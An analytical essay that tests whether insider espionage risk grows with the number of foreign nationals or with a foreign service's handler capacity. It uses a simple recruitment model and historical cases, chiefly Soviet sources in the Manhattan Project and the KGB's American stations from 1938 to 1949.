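# Insider espionage risk: does it scale with foreign-national headcount or with handler capacity?

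## Two explanations of how many insiders a foreign service can recruit

An insider is an employee, official, soldier or contractor with authorised access to secrets. Access means the practical ability to read, copy or remove the protected material, which many people in the same organisation do not have. Insider espionage occurs when an insider passes secrets to a foreign state. An insider who knowingly gives them to a foreign intelligence service becomes its agent. A handler is the staff officer who recruits, directs, meets and pays agents. A station is the group of officers a service keeps in a foreign city, usually inside an embassy, consulate or trade office.

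Governments and companies often see foreign nationals as the main source of insider espionage risk. A foreign national is a person who is not a citizen of the country whose secrets are at stake, so a naturalised citizen is foreign-born but not a foreign national. A foreign service can appeal to a foreign national's patriotism or put pressure on relatives at home. A security manager who worries about this needs to know whether halving the organisation's foreign staff would also halve its espionage risk.

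Companies that build advanced AI have reason to ask whether espionage risk grows with the number of foreign nationals they employ, and their foreign staff became a matter of public dispute in 2026. These companies are spending heavily on protection. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, and that OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned of people who apply for jobs under false identities, and of state-backed actors and competitors who might pressure staff after they join. A false applicant can claim any citizenship, so a count of foreign nationals may miss that person. Pressuring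 existing staff is recruitment in the strict sense, and the size of the foreign workforce might affect it a great deal or hardly at all.

### How a service recruits an insider

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, which Burkett published in the CIA's journal in 2013, describes the six-step cycle that the agency's officers follow. An officer first spots people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want, then assesses whether each person really has the access and what might move him or her to spy. Next, the officer develops a relationship and tests it with small requests, classically for an internal telephone directory. The fourth step is recruitment, when the officer asks the person to become an agent. If the person agrees, the officer trains the agent, sets tasks, holds meetings and collects the material. The cycle ends when the officer passes the agent to a colleague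 or breaks off contact.

Some of these steps take far more effort than others. Spotting can be easy, because people advertise their employers and sometimes their security clearances online. MI5, the British domestic security service, warned that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn for "outreach at scale" on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security (Hui, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). The FBI, MI5 and allied agencies gave a similar warning about approaches to people with classified access (South China Morning Post, *US and ‘Five Eyes’ allies warn of LinkedIn China spying threat*, 2026). Such approaches target citizens as well as foreigners. *Think before you link*, from Britain's protective security authority, NPSA, describes their purpose as recruiting British and other Western nationals.

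Developing a relationship is slow. In CrimeReads' *How the CIA actually recruits an agent to spy*, former CIA officer Douglas London describes a 1986 case in which he cultivated a Middle Eastern official for months, first at the man's office, then over occasional lunches, then in weekly evening meetings at his house. The official criticized his fellow nationals only after several meetings, and took weeks to admit that they treated his minority group badly. The months of meetings led to a single request, which the official could have refused. London says that an officer who pursues someone who will never agree loses the chance to find someone who would.

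Agents who agree to spy continue to take up a case officer's time. Burkett writes that for each hour on the street, an officer spends many more writing up the last meeting, preparing the next one, reviewing current cases and looking for new sources. Neither Burkett nor London gives a number of agents per officer, and London's story is one American's account of one success. Still, both suggest that a service can find potential recruits faster than its officers can get to know them and look after them.

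A foreign service can extend its handler capacity by using intermediaries, such as couriers, party organisers or business brokers, who find agents or collect from them without being staff officers. AI may extend it further. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, argues that one AI system could maintain dozens or hundreds of developing relationships in parallel for months at a time, which no human officer can do. It also predicts that human officers will keep the final decision to recruit, and describes how cameras, phone records and facial recognition have made secret meetings much riskier. So the number of early conversations could grow a hundredfold while the number of agents a service can safely meet grows far less.

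### The two hypotheses, and a third possibility

The headcount hypothesis is that the number of recruited insiders rises in proportion to the number of foreign nationals with access. Something close to it appears in much American writing on China. In *Espionage Against America*, Major and Oleson (2017) cite 100,000 Chinese students and 27,000 official delegations in the United States in 2004 as part of their account of the Chinese threat, and they argue that Chinese intelligence exploits the overseas Chinese population through customs of reciprocal favours. Those figures count everyone who was present, but testing the hypothesis requires knowing how many of them had access to anything secret and how many were ever approached by a Chinese officer.

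Under the capacity hypothesis, the number of insiders a foreign service recruits is limited by how many people it can approach and run, so additional foreign nationals add little to that number. If a station can develop fifty people a year and four hundred suitable candidates already work at the target, one more candidate makes almost no difference.

Neither account explains much about volunteers, insiders who offer secrets to a foreign state without being approached first. They made up more than half of the known American spies in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig's (2017) study for the US Defense Department. A volunteer skips the slow early steps of the recruitment cycle and need not have any tie to the country that receives the secrets. If most spies volunteer, their number should depend on how many people have access to secrets, whatever their nationality,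 and on those people's finances, grievances and loyalties.

The three accounts lead to different expectations, which documented cases can test.

| What changes or varies | Headcount hypothesis | Capacity hypothesis | Mostly volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More foreign nationals gain access | Recruits rise in proportion | Little change once candidates outnumber possible approaches | Spies increase with total access, citizens' access included |
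| A government removes handlers | Little change | Recruits fall until the service replaces the handlers or finds intermediaries | Offers continue, with fewer officers to receive them |
| Comparison across nationalities | Each nationality supplies recruits in proportion to its numbers with access | Recruits cluster where a service has put its officers and money | Citizens supply most spies wherever they hold most of the access |

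### A simple model of recruitment

A little arithmetic shows how the headcount and capacity hypotheses fit together. Suppose that A_f foreign nationals and A_o other people have access to the secrets. A foreign national whom the service approaches agrees with probability p_f, and anyone else with probability p_o. The service can make K approaches a year, and it tries foreign nationals first. The expected number of recruits in a year is then:

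p_f × min(K, A_f) + p_o × min(max(K − A_f, 0), A_o)

The first part covers approaches to foreign nationals, which the service makes until it runs out of approaches or has approached every foreign national. It uses any remaining approaches on everyone else.

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An organisation has 400 foreign nationals and 600 citizens with access. Foreign nationals agree to be recruited 2% of the time and citizens 0.5%. Management replaces some or all of the foreign nationals with citizens, keeping the total at 1,000.

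| Approaches a year (K) | 400 foreign nationals | 200 foreign nationals | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 recruit | 1 recruit | 0.25 recruits |
| 500 | 8.5 recruits | 5.5 recruits | 2.5 recruits |
| 1,000 | 11 recruits | 8 recruits | 5 recruits |

With 50 approaches a year, replacing half the foreign nationals with citizens doesn't reduce expected recruitment, because 200 foreign nationals remain and the service can approach only 50 people. With 500 approaches, the same policy cuts expected recruits from 8.5 to 5.5, or about 35%. In this example the cut is never larger than 37.5% for any value of K, because the service can also approach the citizens who replace the foreign nationals. Halving the foreign staff would halve recruitment only if the service had enough approaches to try every foreign national and citizens never agreed.

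Replacing every foreign national, however, cuts expected recruits from 1 to 0.25 with 50 approaches, because each approach now goes to someone a quarter as likely to accept. Foreign nationals can therefore be more likely to agree even if their number, over a wide range, has no effect on recruitment. Arguments about foreign staff often confuse the two, but evidence on how many foreign nationals have access does not settle how readily they agree, or vice versa.

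Ties abroad give a foreign service leverage, but pressure can backfire, so the rate may not be higher. Major and Oleson describe the case of William Sebold, a naturalised American who visited his parents in Germany in 1939. The Gestapo blackmailed him into spying and passed him to German military intelligence. Sebold alerted the American authorities while still in Germany, then became the radio operator for the German agents in the United States, which enabled the FBI to arrest all 33 members of the network. Burkett also holds that coerced people rarely make good agents, and CIA training discourages coercion. One case is not enough to estimate p_f, but a service that relies on family pressure risks losing agents as well as gaining them.

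Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful. One is that all foreign nationals are equally likely to agree, whereas a good officer looks for the receptive ones. Suppose that 40 of the 400 would agree 10% of the time and the other 360 only about 1.1% of the time, which keeps the average at 2%. A service that could identify those 40 in advance would expect about 4.1 recruits from its 50 approaches. If the foreign staff were halved at random, only 20 receptive people would remain, and expected recruits would fall to about 2.3. Headcount would then matter even though the service could still make only 50 approaches. The capacity hypothesis therefore works best when a service cannot tell in advance who will agree. It would be weaker if AI helped services spot receptive people by sifting personal data for signs of frustration or dissent, as SCSP expects.

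The other doubtful assumption, that K and the rates of agreement are independent, is false. A message from a fake recruiter takes almost no effort to send but nearly always fails. Ten thousand messages with a success rate of 0.01% yield one expected recruit, the same as fifty careful approaches at 2%. A large count of online contacts therefore does not by itself show that a service has overcome its limits.

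Volunteers need a separate term. If one insider in a thousand offered secrets each year, regardless of nationality, the organisation in the example would have one volunteer a year under every staffing policy in the table. A service with 50 approaches would then gain as many spies from volunteers as from recruiting.

### Why known cases mislead

Counting known spies is a poor test of these explanations because the public record consists mostly of spies who were caught, and some kinds of spy are more likely to be caught than others. Suppose ten spies are foreign nationals and ten are citizens. If investigators find 40% of the foreign nationals and 10% of the citizens, the record will show four foreign nationals and one citizen. Foreign nationals will appear to do 80% of the spying when they do half of it. If investigators respond by looking even harder at foreign nationals, the next set of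 figures will seem to confirm the first.

The bias can also run towards citizens and volunteers. Herbig notes that the FBI watches the entrances of embassies likely to receive secrets and tries to tap their telephones. Volunteers most often go to embassies. Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a Washington stenographic company, called the Soviet Military Office in 1985 to say that he was coming. The FBI noted his visits, telephoned him posing as Soviet officials, and arrested him after he asked for $5,000. It would not have caught an insider this way if a handler had cultivated him quietly and met him elsewhere. Herbig's study covers only American citizens, so it cannot show how often foreign nationals spy. Its 209 people are the known cases, and Herbig has no doubt that there are others.

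Investigators' attention also shifts over time. By Major and Oleson's count, the FBI arrested one person for espionage between 1966 and 1974 and military counterintelligence arrested 13, which is fewer than two a year. From 1975 to 1992, American counterintelligence arrested or charged 125 people, about seven a year. Major and Oleson attribute the low early count partly to the FBI's preoccupation with domestic protest groups. They credit the later rise partly to 20 Soviet intelligence officers whom the FBI and CIA recruited, and partly to a 1980 law that let prosecutors use classified evidence without making it public. Some of the increase probably came from more spying, since Herbig found that an unusual number of Americans began spying in the 1980s, but the arrest figures alone don't show how much.

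Prosecutors' choice of charges also affects conviction counts, so convictions under one law can rise or fall while the number of spies stays the same. Herbig reports that since 2001 prosecutors have charged twice as many people with acting as unregistered foreign agents as in any earlier decade, possibly because that offence requires less proof of intent than espionage does.

A recruiting service's own files avoid some of these problems because they include agents who were never arrested. But officers whose careers depend on recruitment have a motive to list talkative acquaintances as agents. Mass expulsions of intelligence officers offer a different test, since the number of handlers drops on a known date while the insiders stay in place. Even then, the number of arrests is a poor measure, because counterintelligence officers find agents partly by following handlers, and expelling the handlers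 makes the remaining agents harder to find.

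## Soviet sources inside the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union had at least six sources in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War with British and Canadian partners. The case bears on both hypotheses because many foreign-born scientists had access to the project's secrets, while Soviet intelligence had few people free to collect from agents. Those people were split between two rival services, the GRU (military intelligence) and the state security service later called the KGB.

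### Who had access

At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. Most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, and knew little about the bomb itself. Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico, designed the bomb and had some 2,000 to 3,000 staff by mid-1945. About two dozen of them belonged to the British Mission, a group of scientists sent under a wartime agreement. These figures are approximate, so any rate of spying calculated from them is rough.

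The British Mission was only part of the foreign-born staff. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, came from Germany, and the mathematician John von Neumann came from Hungary. Both had become American citizens, so a count of foreign nationals would have left them out while including every British scientist.

Not everyone at Los Alamos had access to the whole design. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) explains that the laboratory gave employees outside the scientific staff only the information they needed for their tasks. Scientists had broader access and could attend technical meetings across divisions.

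Security officers were mainly looking for German spies. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, ranks the Soviets fourth among counterintelligence priorities, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. But officials also screened workers for Communist ties. Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1* (2007), which contains extracts he copied from KGB files, includes a 1942 report by a courier whom a project chemist had invited to apply for a job. The chemist then remembered the courier's Communist past and warned that the FBI checked every worker thoroughly.

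### The six known sources

| Source | Birth and citizenship | Work | Route into spying | Who collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | German-born, British citizen | Senior physicist, New York then Los Alamos | GRU recruitment in Britain, through a German Communist | Harry Gold, while he was in America |
| Theodore Hall | American-born citizen | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Volunteered | Saville Sax, then Lona Cohen |
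| David Greenglass | American-born citizen | Machinist, Los Alamos | Wife and brother-in-law | Julius Rosenberg; Gold in June 1945 |
| Oscar Seborer | American-born citizen | Electrical technician, Oak Ridge then Los Alamos | Family friend | Isidore Needleman |
| George Koval | American-born, later lived in the Soviet Union | Radiation safety, Oak Ridge and Ohio | GRU recruitment in Moscow | Uncertain |
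| Alan Nunn May | British-born citizen | Physicist, Montreal | GRU approach | A GRU officer in Canada |

Fuchs was a refugee from Nazi Germany who became a British citizen in 1942. Haynes says that Fuchs contacted Soviet intelligence through the Communist Party in 1943, but a GRU letter in Vassiliev dates his recruitment to August 1941, and the GRU listed deliveries of his material from that September. It is less clear who approached whom. Fuchs told Gold in 1944 that he "could hardly believe it" when he heard that Soviet intelligence wanted him. Either way, he was already an agent when Britain sent him to America in late 1943, so no Soviet officer in the United States had to find or persuade him. The GRU then passed him to the KGB.

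Hall had trouble reaching a Soviet official. On leave in New York in October 1944, the 19-year-old went to a company that distributed Soviet films, where the director refused to discuss a military matter and sent him to a journalist on a Russian-language newspaper. Hall gave the journalist a written report on Los Alamos and explained that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Several days later he still had not met a Soviet official, so his friend Sax took a copy of the report to the Soviet consulate.

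Greenglass became a source through his family. The Army had drafted him as a machinist and happened to send him to Los Alamos. His brother-in-law Rosenberg, who ran a network of engineers for the KGB, recruited Greenglass's wife Ruth in November 1944 and briefed her three times before she visited her husband, who agreed to help. KGB headquarters then decided not to send an officer to meet him, because meetings between relatives would not arouse suspicion.

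Klehr and Haynes (2019) first publicly identified Seborer, using FBI files, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. He came from a New York family with many Communist connections, and Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, had been his eldest brother's friend since university. What he gave away is uncertain. Needleman told a friend, who was secretly an FBI informant, that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but a 1947 KGB message described what was almost certainly his group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that he had supplied the GRU before the KGB took over the group, though their evidence is circumstantial. Carr finds that Seborer worked on the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators, and judges his information roughly as valuable as Greenglass's.

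Koval's case shows how little citizenship can reveal about loyalty. His Communist parents took him from the United States to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s, and he earned an engineering degree in Moscow. The GRU recruited him and sent him back under his own name, but he gained access to the project through the Army, which later drafted him, gave him technical training and assigned him there. Haynes attributes the assignment to "sheer luck", but warns that little GRU material has become public and that some of Koval's story may be unreliable.

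Nunn May worked in the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. In August 1943 the head of KGB foreign intelligence complained that his service and the GRU were both pursuing May in London. In 1945 May gave a GRU officer in Canada reports and small samples of uranium. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk who defected that September, exposed May. A British court sent May to prison in 1946.

Six is a minimum. Haynes also counts Clarence Hiskey, a Wisconsin-born chemist who worked for the GRU, and Russell McNutt, an American engineer who, at Rosenberg's urging, took a job with the New York firm that designed part of Oak Ridge. The Department of Defense's *Venona*, a history of the Soviet cables that American codebreakers read, notes that most of the cover names in them remain unidentified. The Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online* notes that Vassiliev had limited access to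 KGB files.

### Did foreign staff spy more often?

Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was a foreign national. He was one of 24 members of the British Mission, a rate of about 4%, compared with about 0.12% for the Americans (three of roughly 2,500). On these figures, a member of the Mission was about 35 times as likely to spy as an American.

That ratio depends on a single case, Fuchs. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.1% to 21% for one case in 24 and about 0.02% to 0.35% for three in 2,500, overlap slightly. If four spies were scattered at random through the laboratory, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one was in a group of 24. That low probability would be fair evidence against the British Mission if someone had singled it out beforehand, but the Mission attracts attention because Fuchs was in it. Similarly, all three American spies came from New York City,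 but nobody infers that New Yorkers needed special watching.

The apparent difference also depends on who counts as foreign, and it shrinks quickly as the group gets larger. If, for illustration, including naturalized citizens brought the group to 100 people, its rate would fall to 1%, and chance alone would put at least one of the four spies in it about 15% of the time.

Evidence from Britain makes refugees look somewhat more important. Engelbert Broda, an Austrian Communist at a Cambridge laboratory, could read American reports that Britain received under the exchange agreement. In August 1943 the KGB called him its main source on atomic work in both countries. He once lent the KGB a colleague's library key to copy, which let it obtain every American report in the latest batch. But an English secretary at a metals research association also gave the London station more than 35 reports, and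 John Cairncross, a British official, had supplied the first atomic documents in 1941.

Fuchs was German and Broda was Austrian, but both spied for the Soviet Union, so their cases don't fit the usual fear that a foreign employee's home country will appeal to their patriotism or threaten their relatives. Germany had much more chance than the Soviet Union to use ties of birth and family at Los Alamos, yet Haynes knows of no successful German penetration of the project. Many of the refugees had fled the Nazis and had good reason to refuse to spy for them. German intelligence in America was also weak, since its radio operator, Sebold, worked for the FBI. The capacity hypothesis would predict the lack of known German agents despite the large pool of people born in German territory, but the refugees' hatred of the Nazis could explain it just as well.

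A count of spies also omits how much damage each one can do. Carr and Los Alamos National Laboratory both rank Fuchs as the most damaging wartime spy at Los Alamos. Before he arrived, he had helped design the control system of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and at Los Alamos he knew something about the work of every major division. In April 1944 he had complained to the KGB that the Americans in New York were limiting his work and withholding information. Similar limits at Los Alamos would have made him less useful as a spy, but they would also have kept a gifted physicist from much of the work he had come to do.

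### Communist ties

A connection to Communism predicted spying far better than nationality did, and all six sources had one. Fuchs had secretly belonged to the German Communist Party, and Hall had been in the Young Communist League. Greenglass, Koval and May were Communists, and Seborer grew up among Communists. Hiskey and McNutt were Communists too.

Part of the explanation is that Soviet intelligence looked for agents through Communist parties. Fuchs, Greenglass and Seborer all came to it through Communist friends or relatives. In New York, a party official with the cover name Echo kept track of secret members and regularly suggested people to the KGB. People outside these circles were less likely to be approached, even if they were willing. According to Haynes, the KGB avoided recruiting American Communists in the 1930s because the FBI would suspect them first. Then Stalin's purges wrecked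 its American networks, and in the early 1940s it began using Communists much more. If an intelligence service returned to the KGB's earlier caution, Communist ties would be a less useful warning sign.

Most people with Communist connections would not have been spies. If, for illustration, 100 people at Los Alamos had such connections and four of them were spies, the other 96 would be innocent. The KGB often misjudged sympathisers. It pursued Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, from 1941 until 1945 because of his Communist associations, and Haynes concludes that he rebuffed every approach known to historians. At Los Alamos, a physicist who shared a room with Hall said that he would tell Soviet representatives about the bomb if he could. When Hall hinted that he had already done something similar, the man became frightened, took back what he had said and moved out two weeks later.

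A check on current party membership would also have missed some sources. Hall had drifted away from the Young Communist League before he went to Los Alamos, and Klehr and Haynes describe Seborer as apparently distant from his siblings' open Communist ties. Navy officials called Seborer a security risk in 1949, but a review board overturned the decision. His case shows that background checks could identify the right person and that family associations alone were weak grounds for dismissal.

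### How a shared courier exposed the network

Fuchs first met Gold, an American chemist who worked as a KGB courier, in New York on 5 February 1944. By April he had warned the KGB that his group's work would probably end in July, and that he would then either return to England or go to a laboratory in New Mexico. Neither side made a workable plan for a move to New Mexico. Gold was also collecting from industrial sources and missed some of his meetings with Fuchs. Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August, before Gold next appeared, and had nobody there to contact.

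In November Gold learned from Fuchs's sister that her brother had not left for England. He met Fuchs at her house in Massachusetts on 21 February 1945, about six months after the move. Fuchs handed over notes, refused $1,000, and arranged the next meeting for June in New Mexico. Staff could leave Los Alamos for only one day a month, and Fuchs wanted as few meetings near the laboratory as possible. The KGB had nearly lost its best atomic source because it had one overworked courier and no reliable way to send a message.

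Shortly before the June trip, the KGB told Gold to visit a second source while he was there. He collected papers from Fuchs, then went to Ruth Greenglass's rented flat in Albuquerque, where her husband gave him more. The trip was a success at the time. Gold delivered both sets of papers on 11 June, and Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall independently reported that a test explosion would take place in July. With three sources in different jobs, the KGB could check one account against another. But Gold could now identify two spies in the same laboratory. Haynes says the KGB used him for both because it apparently had nobody else to send.

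Because Gold had met both Fuchs and Greenglass, the FBI was able to trace one from the other in 1950. American codebreakers had found references to a senior scientist in Soviet cables, and the FBI identified him as Fuchs. British investigators questioned him until he confessed. He did not know Gold's name, but he described his courier's appearance, technical background and meeting dates closely enough for the FBI to suspect Gold, whom it already knew from other cases. Agents searched Gold's home and found a map of Santa Fe. Gold confessed and told them about an Army sergeant he had met at an address in Albuquerque. That led the FBI to Greenglass, who named Rosenberg.

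On 10 April 1950, more than a month before Gold's arrest, KGB headquarters warned its New York officers that Gold might link Fuchs to the Greenglasses and Rosenberg, and suggested sending the Greenglasses abroad. Ruth Greenglass was expecting a baby and recovering from serious burns, and the couple first asked for three more months. By 7 June the FBI was watching their home.

Haynes argues that without the shared courier there would never have been a Rosenberg case. That may go too far, because Rosenberg also appears in the decoded cables under the cover names Antenna and Liberal, according to the Department of Defense's history. But the cables did not provide the testimony that Gold and Greenglass gave. The same cables pointed to Hall, whose couriers were Sax and later Cohen, and he never stood trial. Seborer, whose contact was Needleman, left America in 1951 without the FBI suspecting him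 of espionage. Having separate couriers seems to have protected both men.

### Would more officers have found more sources?

Some evidence suggests that limited handler capacity held back Soviet atomic espionage. In August 1944 KGB headquarters rebuked the New York station for failing to identify a person who had brought a top-secret document about the bomb to the consulate. The KGB may have lost a volunteer because nobody dealt with the visitor properly. Another agent, recruited in 1935, took a job at the Oak Ridge plant in December 1944 on KGB instructions, but the station repeatedly failed to contact him. According to a KGB plan written after the war, the service had done no atomic work in the western United States since early 1944 because it had no suitable officers there. The plan proposed a two-person station in San Francisco.

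More officers would also have meant more time for each case. In October 1945 the New York station considered George Gamow, a Russian-born physicist. The officer in charge of scientific intelligence estimated that cultivating him would take at least three months and three or four meetings, with more work to follow if he agreed. Running an existing agent could take almost as much care. After security officials questioned Sax when he visited Hall, the station decided not to send him again and chose Cohen, who had a doctor's note recommending a long holiday. Hall postponed their meeting until 18 August, so more than two weeks after Hiroshima the station still had no agent reports on the bombing.

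Other failures had nothing to do with a shortage of staff. McNutt refused to move from New York to Oak Ridge, even after the KGB offered to make up the money. The move would have raised his pay only from $75 to $80 a week, and he would have had to leave his family and a summer hotel in which he had invested $20,000. The KGB also spent years trying to recruit Hiskey, unaware that the GRU had instructed him to ignore the KGB's approaches. More KGB officers would have wasted more effort on him, some of which a single service running both networks might have saved.

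Surveillance also limited Soviet espionage, and more Soviet officers could have made that problem worse. In 1943 the physicist Joseph Weinberg, who worked at Berkeley, where part of the early research took place, visited the local Communist organiser Steve Nelson and offered to help the Soviet Union. The FBI had bugged Nelson's house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project. In 1944 the chemist Martin Kamen had lunch with a KGB officer from the San Francisco consulate. FBI and Army teams, each unaware of the other, tried to enter the restaurant at the same time to watch them. The project dismissed Kamen, who later testified that he and the officer had talked only about nuclear medicine. In Chicago the FBI saw Hiskey with a GRU officer, and the Army called Hiskey up and posted him to rural Canada.

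The FBI noticed Weinberg and Hiskey because it was already watching the people they met. Kamen was under surveillance himself, but the project dismissed him only after his lunch with the KGB officer. The Army acted before there was enough evidence to prosecute, so none of these cases led to an espionage conviction. An extra officer whom the FBI already knew might have lost the Soviets potential sources. Someone like Cohen, whom the FBI was not following, was more useful to them.

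With more officers and couriers, the KGB would probably have gained a few sources, most likely by following up people who had already offered help or agreed to spy. It would more certainly have made its existing network safer and received reports sooner. But a larger New York station could not have arranged for Hall to volunteer, for Fuchs to arrive already an agent, or for the Army to send Greenglass to Los Alamos. A smaller station, though, might have failed to use these opportunities.

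## How many agents the Soviet stations in America could run, 1938–1949

Besides atomic espionage, officers at the Soviet stations in New York and Washington collected documents from the Treasury, the State Department and American intelligence, watched Russian émigrés and tried to stop Soviet sailors from deserting. Enough of the stations' internal correspondence is now public to show roughly how many agents one officer could handle and what happened to agents who lost their officer.

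### The notes and the cables

Much of the evidence comes from notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer working as a journalist, took in the KGB archive between 1994 and 1996. Russia's foreign intelligence service had agreed to let him research a book with an American historian. Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*, explain that he could copy passages by hand but not photocopy them. His notes fill 1,115 pages. The archive remains closed, so nobody can compare them with the originals.

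Haynes and Klehr later wrote a book with Vassiliev, so they have a stake in defending his notes, but they have a good argument that the notes are genuine. Some cables that American codebreakers could read only in part appear in the notes with the gaps filled, and the people Vassiliev names fit the biographical details in the cables. Haynes and Klehr accept that he may have miscopied some words and that he sometimes forgot to mark where a quotation ended.

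The notes are most controversial on the subject of Alger Hiss, a State Department official whom a jury convicted of perjury in 1950 after he denied passing documents to a Soviet courier. *Alexander Vassiliev*, an article on a website sympathetic to Hiss, describes the notes as summaries and copied excerpts that contain relatively little about his case. A summary is weaker evidence than a copied passage when the case against one person rests on a single line. The difference matters less for station staffing, because officers in Moscow and America complained to each other about it for years.

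The other source is Venona, the American project to decrypt Soviet cables. Soviet clerks enciphered their messages with pages of random numbers that they were supposed to use only once, but the Soviet manufacturer had produced extra copies of some pages, which made some messages breakable. Venona is a good source only for 1944. By the Department of Defense's count, the codebreakers translated at least part of 49% of the messages that the KGB's New York station sent to Moscow that year, compared with 15% for 1943, about 4% for 1945 and under 2% for 1942. They translated only one message from 1939 to 1941. For the years of the purge and the collapse, this section therefore relies mostly on Vassiliev's notes.

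### Agents without officers

Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938 removed officers who knew the American agents personally, including Gutzeit, a former station chief in the United States. About twelve years later, Soviet foreign intelligence was still trying to find out whom its station had known. Vassiliev's *Black Notebook* records that in May 1950 the service was waiting for the security ministry to send it Gutzeit's interrogation file, because he had named 25 people he had worked with.

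Another officer, cover-named Brit, ran away in 1938, according to a pencilled note in the file. The New York station apparently never learned this, and in 1941 it suspected that the FBI had taken him. When the station sent a new man to one of Brit's old agents, the agent was nervous and distrustful. An acquaintance who knew nothing about the new man had advised the agent to avoid him. The agent soon came under suspicion at work and lost his job.

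The clearest case is Iskhak Akhmerov, an officer who lived in America under a false name with no open connection to any Soviet office. When he left at the end of the 1930s, at least five agents lost contact with the KGB. They included Laurence Duggan, a State Department adviser on Latin America, and Michael Straight, who had friends in the White House. In February 1941 headquarters sent the New York station a password and a handwritten note for approaching Gerald Graze, another of these agents, at his apartment, but he was still on the list of inactive agents that November. The same month, the station told Moscow that it could not replace an unsuitable handler "due to a shortage of qualified operatives".

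These people had not moved or, as far as the KGB knew, changed sides. When Akhmerov left, the number of working spies in Washington fell by five while the number of potential spies stayed the same, as the capacity hypothesis predicts. The purge was not the only cause of such losses. In 1934 the KGB's planners had already complained that they could no longer reach people they found in old files, because work with them had lapsed for so long.

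Akhmerov returned before America entered the war and found it hard to win back agents the KGB had lost touch with. Duggan would talk but refused to meet more than about once every six weeks. Straight avoided meetings and told Akhmerov that he had serious disagreements with the American Communists. The Army drafted Straight in 1943, and the KGB lost touch with him again. Akhmerov's superior blamed the long interruption for most of this trouble. Headquarters also remembered that Straight had not accepted Stalin's 1939 pact with Hitler, an objection that having more officers could not have changed.

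### Zarubin's turn to the Communist Party

Vasily Zarubin took over as station chief in January 1942 and left in August 1944. Message traffic suggests that the KGB was rebuilding quickly. The Department of Defense estimates that the New York station sent Moscow 335 messages in 1940, 721 in 1941 and 1,277 in 1942.

After returning to Moscow, Zarubin wrote a long, frustrated report on his work. When he arrived, he had no leads to anyone who could supply political information. His officers worked at the consulate and other Soviet offices, where they met few useful people and had almost no prospect of meeting more. Moscow had also ordered him to find people to send into occupied Europe. Selecting and training these people took up a great deal of his officers' time, and he concluded that the effort was largely "for nothing".

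Zarubin had little success with émigrés. About 200,000 had come from Germany. Most were Jewish, and most had become American citizens or hoped to. A few dozen were politically active, and Zarubin called them "fierce enemies of the USSR". He did learn of three German-born Americans in the German section of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), America's wartime intelligence agency. His station made contact with one, Franz Neumann, but Zarubin admitted that it had not used him well. The size of the émigré population would have been a very poor guide to the number of Soviet sources in it.

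So Zarubin turned to the American Communist Party, some of whose members were taking jobs in new wartime agencies. Its leaders had no list of suitable people to give him but promised to help. Zarubin names seven people whom the station recruited on tips from Communists. Five left their posts before he could make much use of them, and he dropped the other two, whom he had overestimated. In August 1942 headquarters told him that he had not completed a single recruitment with good results, and warned him not to base his work on the Party.

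### What Golos added

The Party's most important contribution was Jacob Golos, an American citizen who used a travel agency and a shipping company as cover. He had worked for the KGB for years and had sources throughout the government. In June 1941 his handler, an officer with the cover name Leonid, reported that he met Golos every week and that all the station's business now ran through him. On one of Leonid's reports, someone at headquarters wrote, "What, is Sound [Golos] a wizard?" The station knew some of the agents who supplied Golos only by their cover names.

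Leonid specialised in forged documents, photography and surveillance, and had no experience of running agents. A station with so few qualified people could still receive material from dozens of sources, because Golos and his assistants did the travelling, collected the material and reassured the sources. Such an intermediary multiplies a service's capacity, because one officer meets one person, who meets several others, some of whom have sources of their own.

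The largest branch belonged to Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist. Zarubin's report describes seven other people in or around his group, among them Harry White, a senior Treasury official, and Lauchlin Currie, who had advised President Roosevelt. Their ties to the group varied widely. Ludwig Ullmann, a statistician for the Army Air Forces, photographed documents and knew all the group's business. White passed on information when he chose but gave no documents. Currie was only an acquaintance, and two members got political news from him.

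According to Zarubin, at least five sources in the wider Golos network did not know they were working for Soviet intelligence. Some believed their information went to Earl Browder, the Party's leader. If he was right, these sources were not yet agents in the strict sense, and Zarubin wrote of "educating" them to become agents. The deception made recruitment easier, since a Communist who would have refused a Soviet officer might help a comrade. One of the five was Duncan Lee, a lawyer at OSS. In May 1944 he told his contact that he would be killed if his information was going to the Soviet Union, and she assured him that it went to Browder.

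The arrangement caused other problems. Headquarters calculated that 45% of the agent material in one 1,540-page mailing was newspaper information. It complained that Silvermaster sent a random mixture because nobody gave him specific tasks. Golos would not let the KGB deal with his people directly. He believed that Soviet officers did not understand Americans and that turning Communists into agents corrupted them. When Zarubin pressed him in November 1943 to hand over some of the network, Golos threatened to stop work. He then grudgingly agreed to transfer several people, but died before the next meeting.

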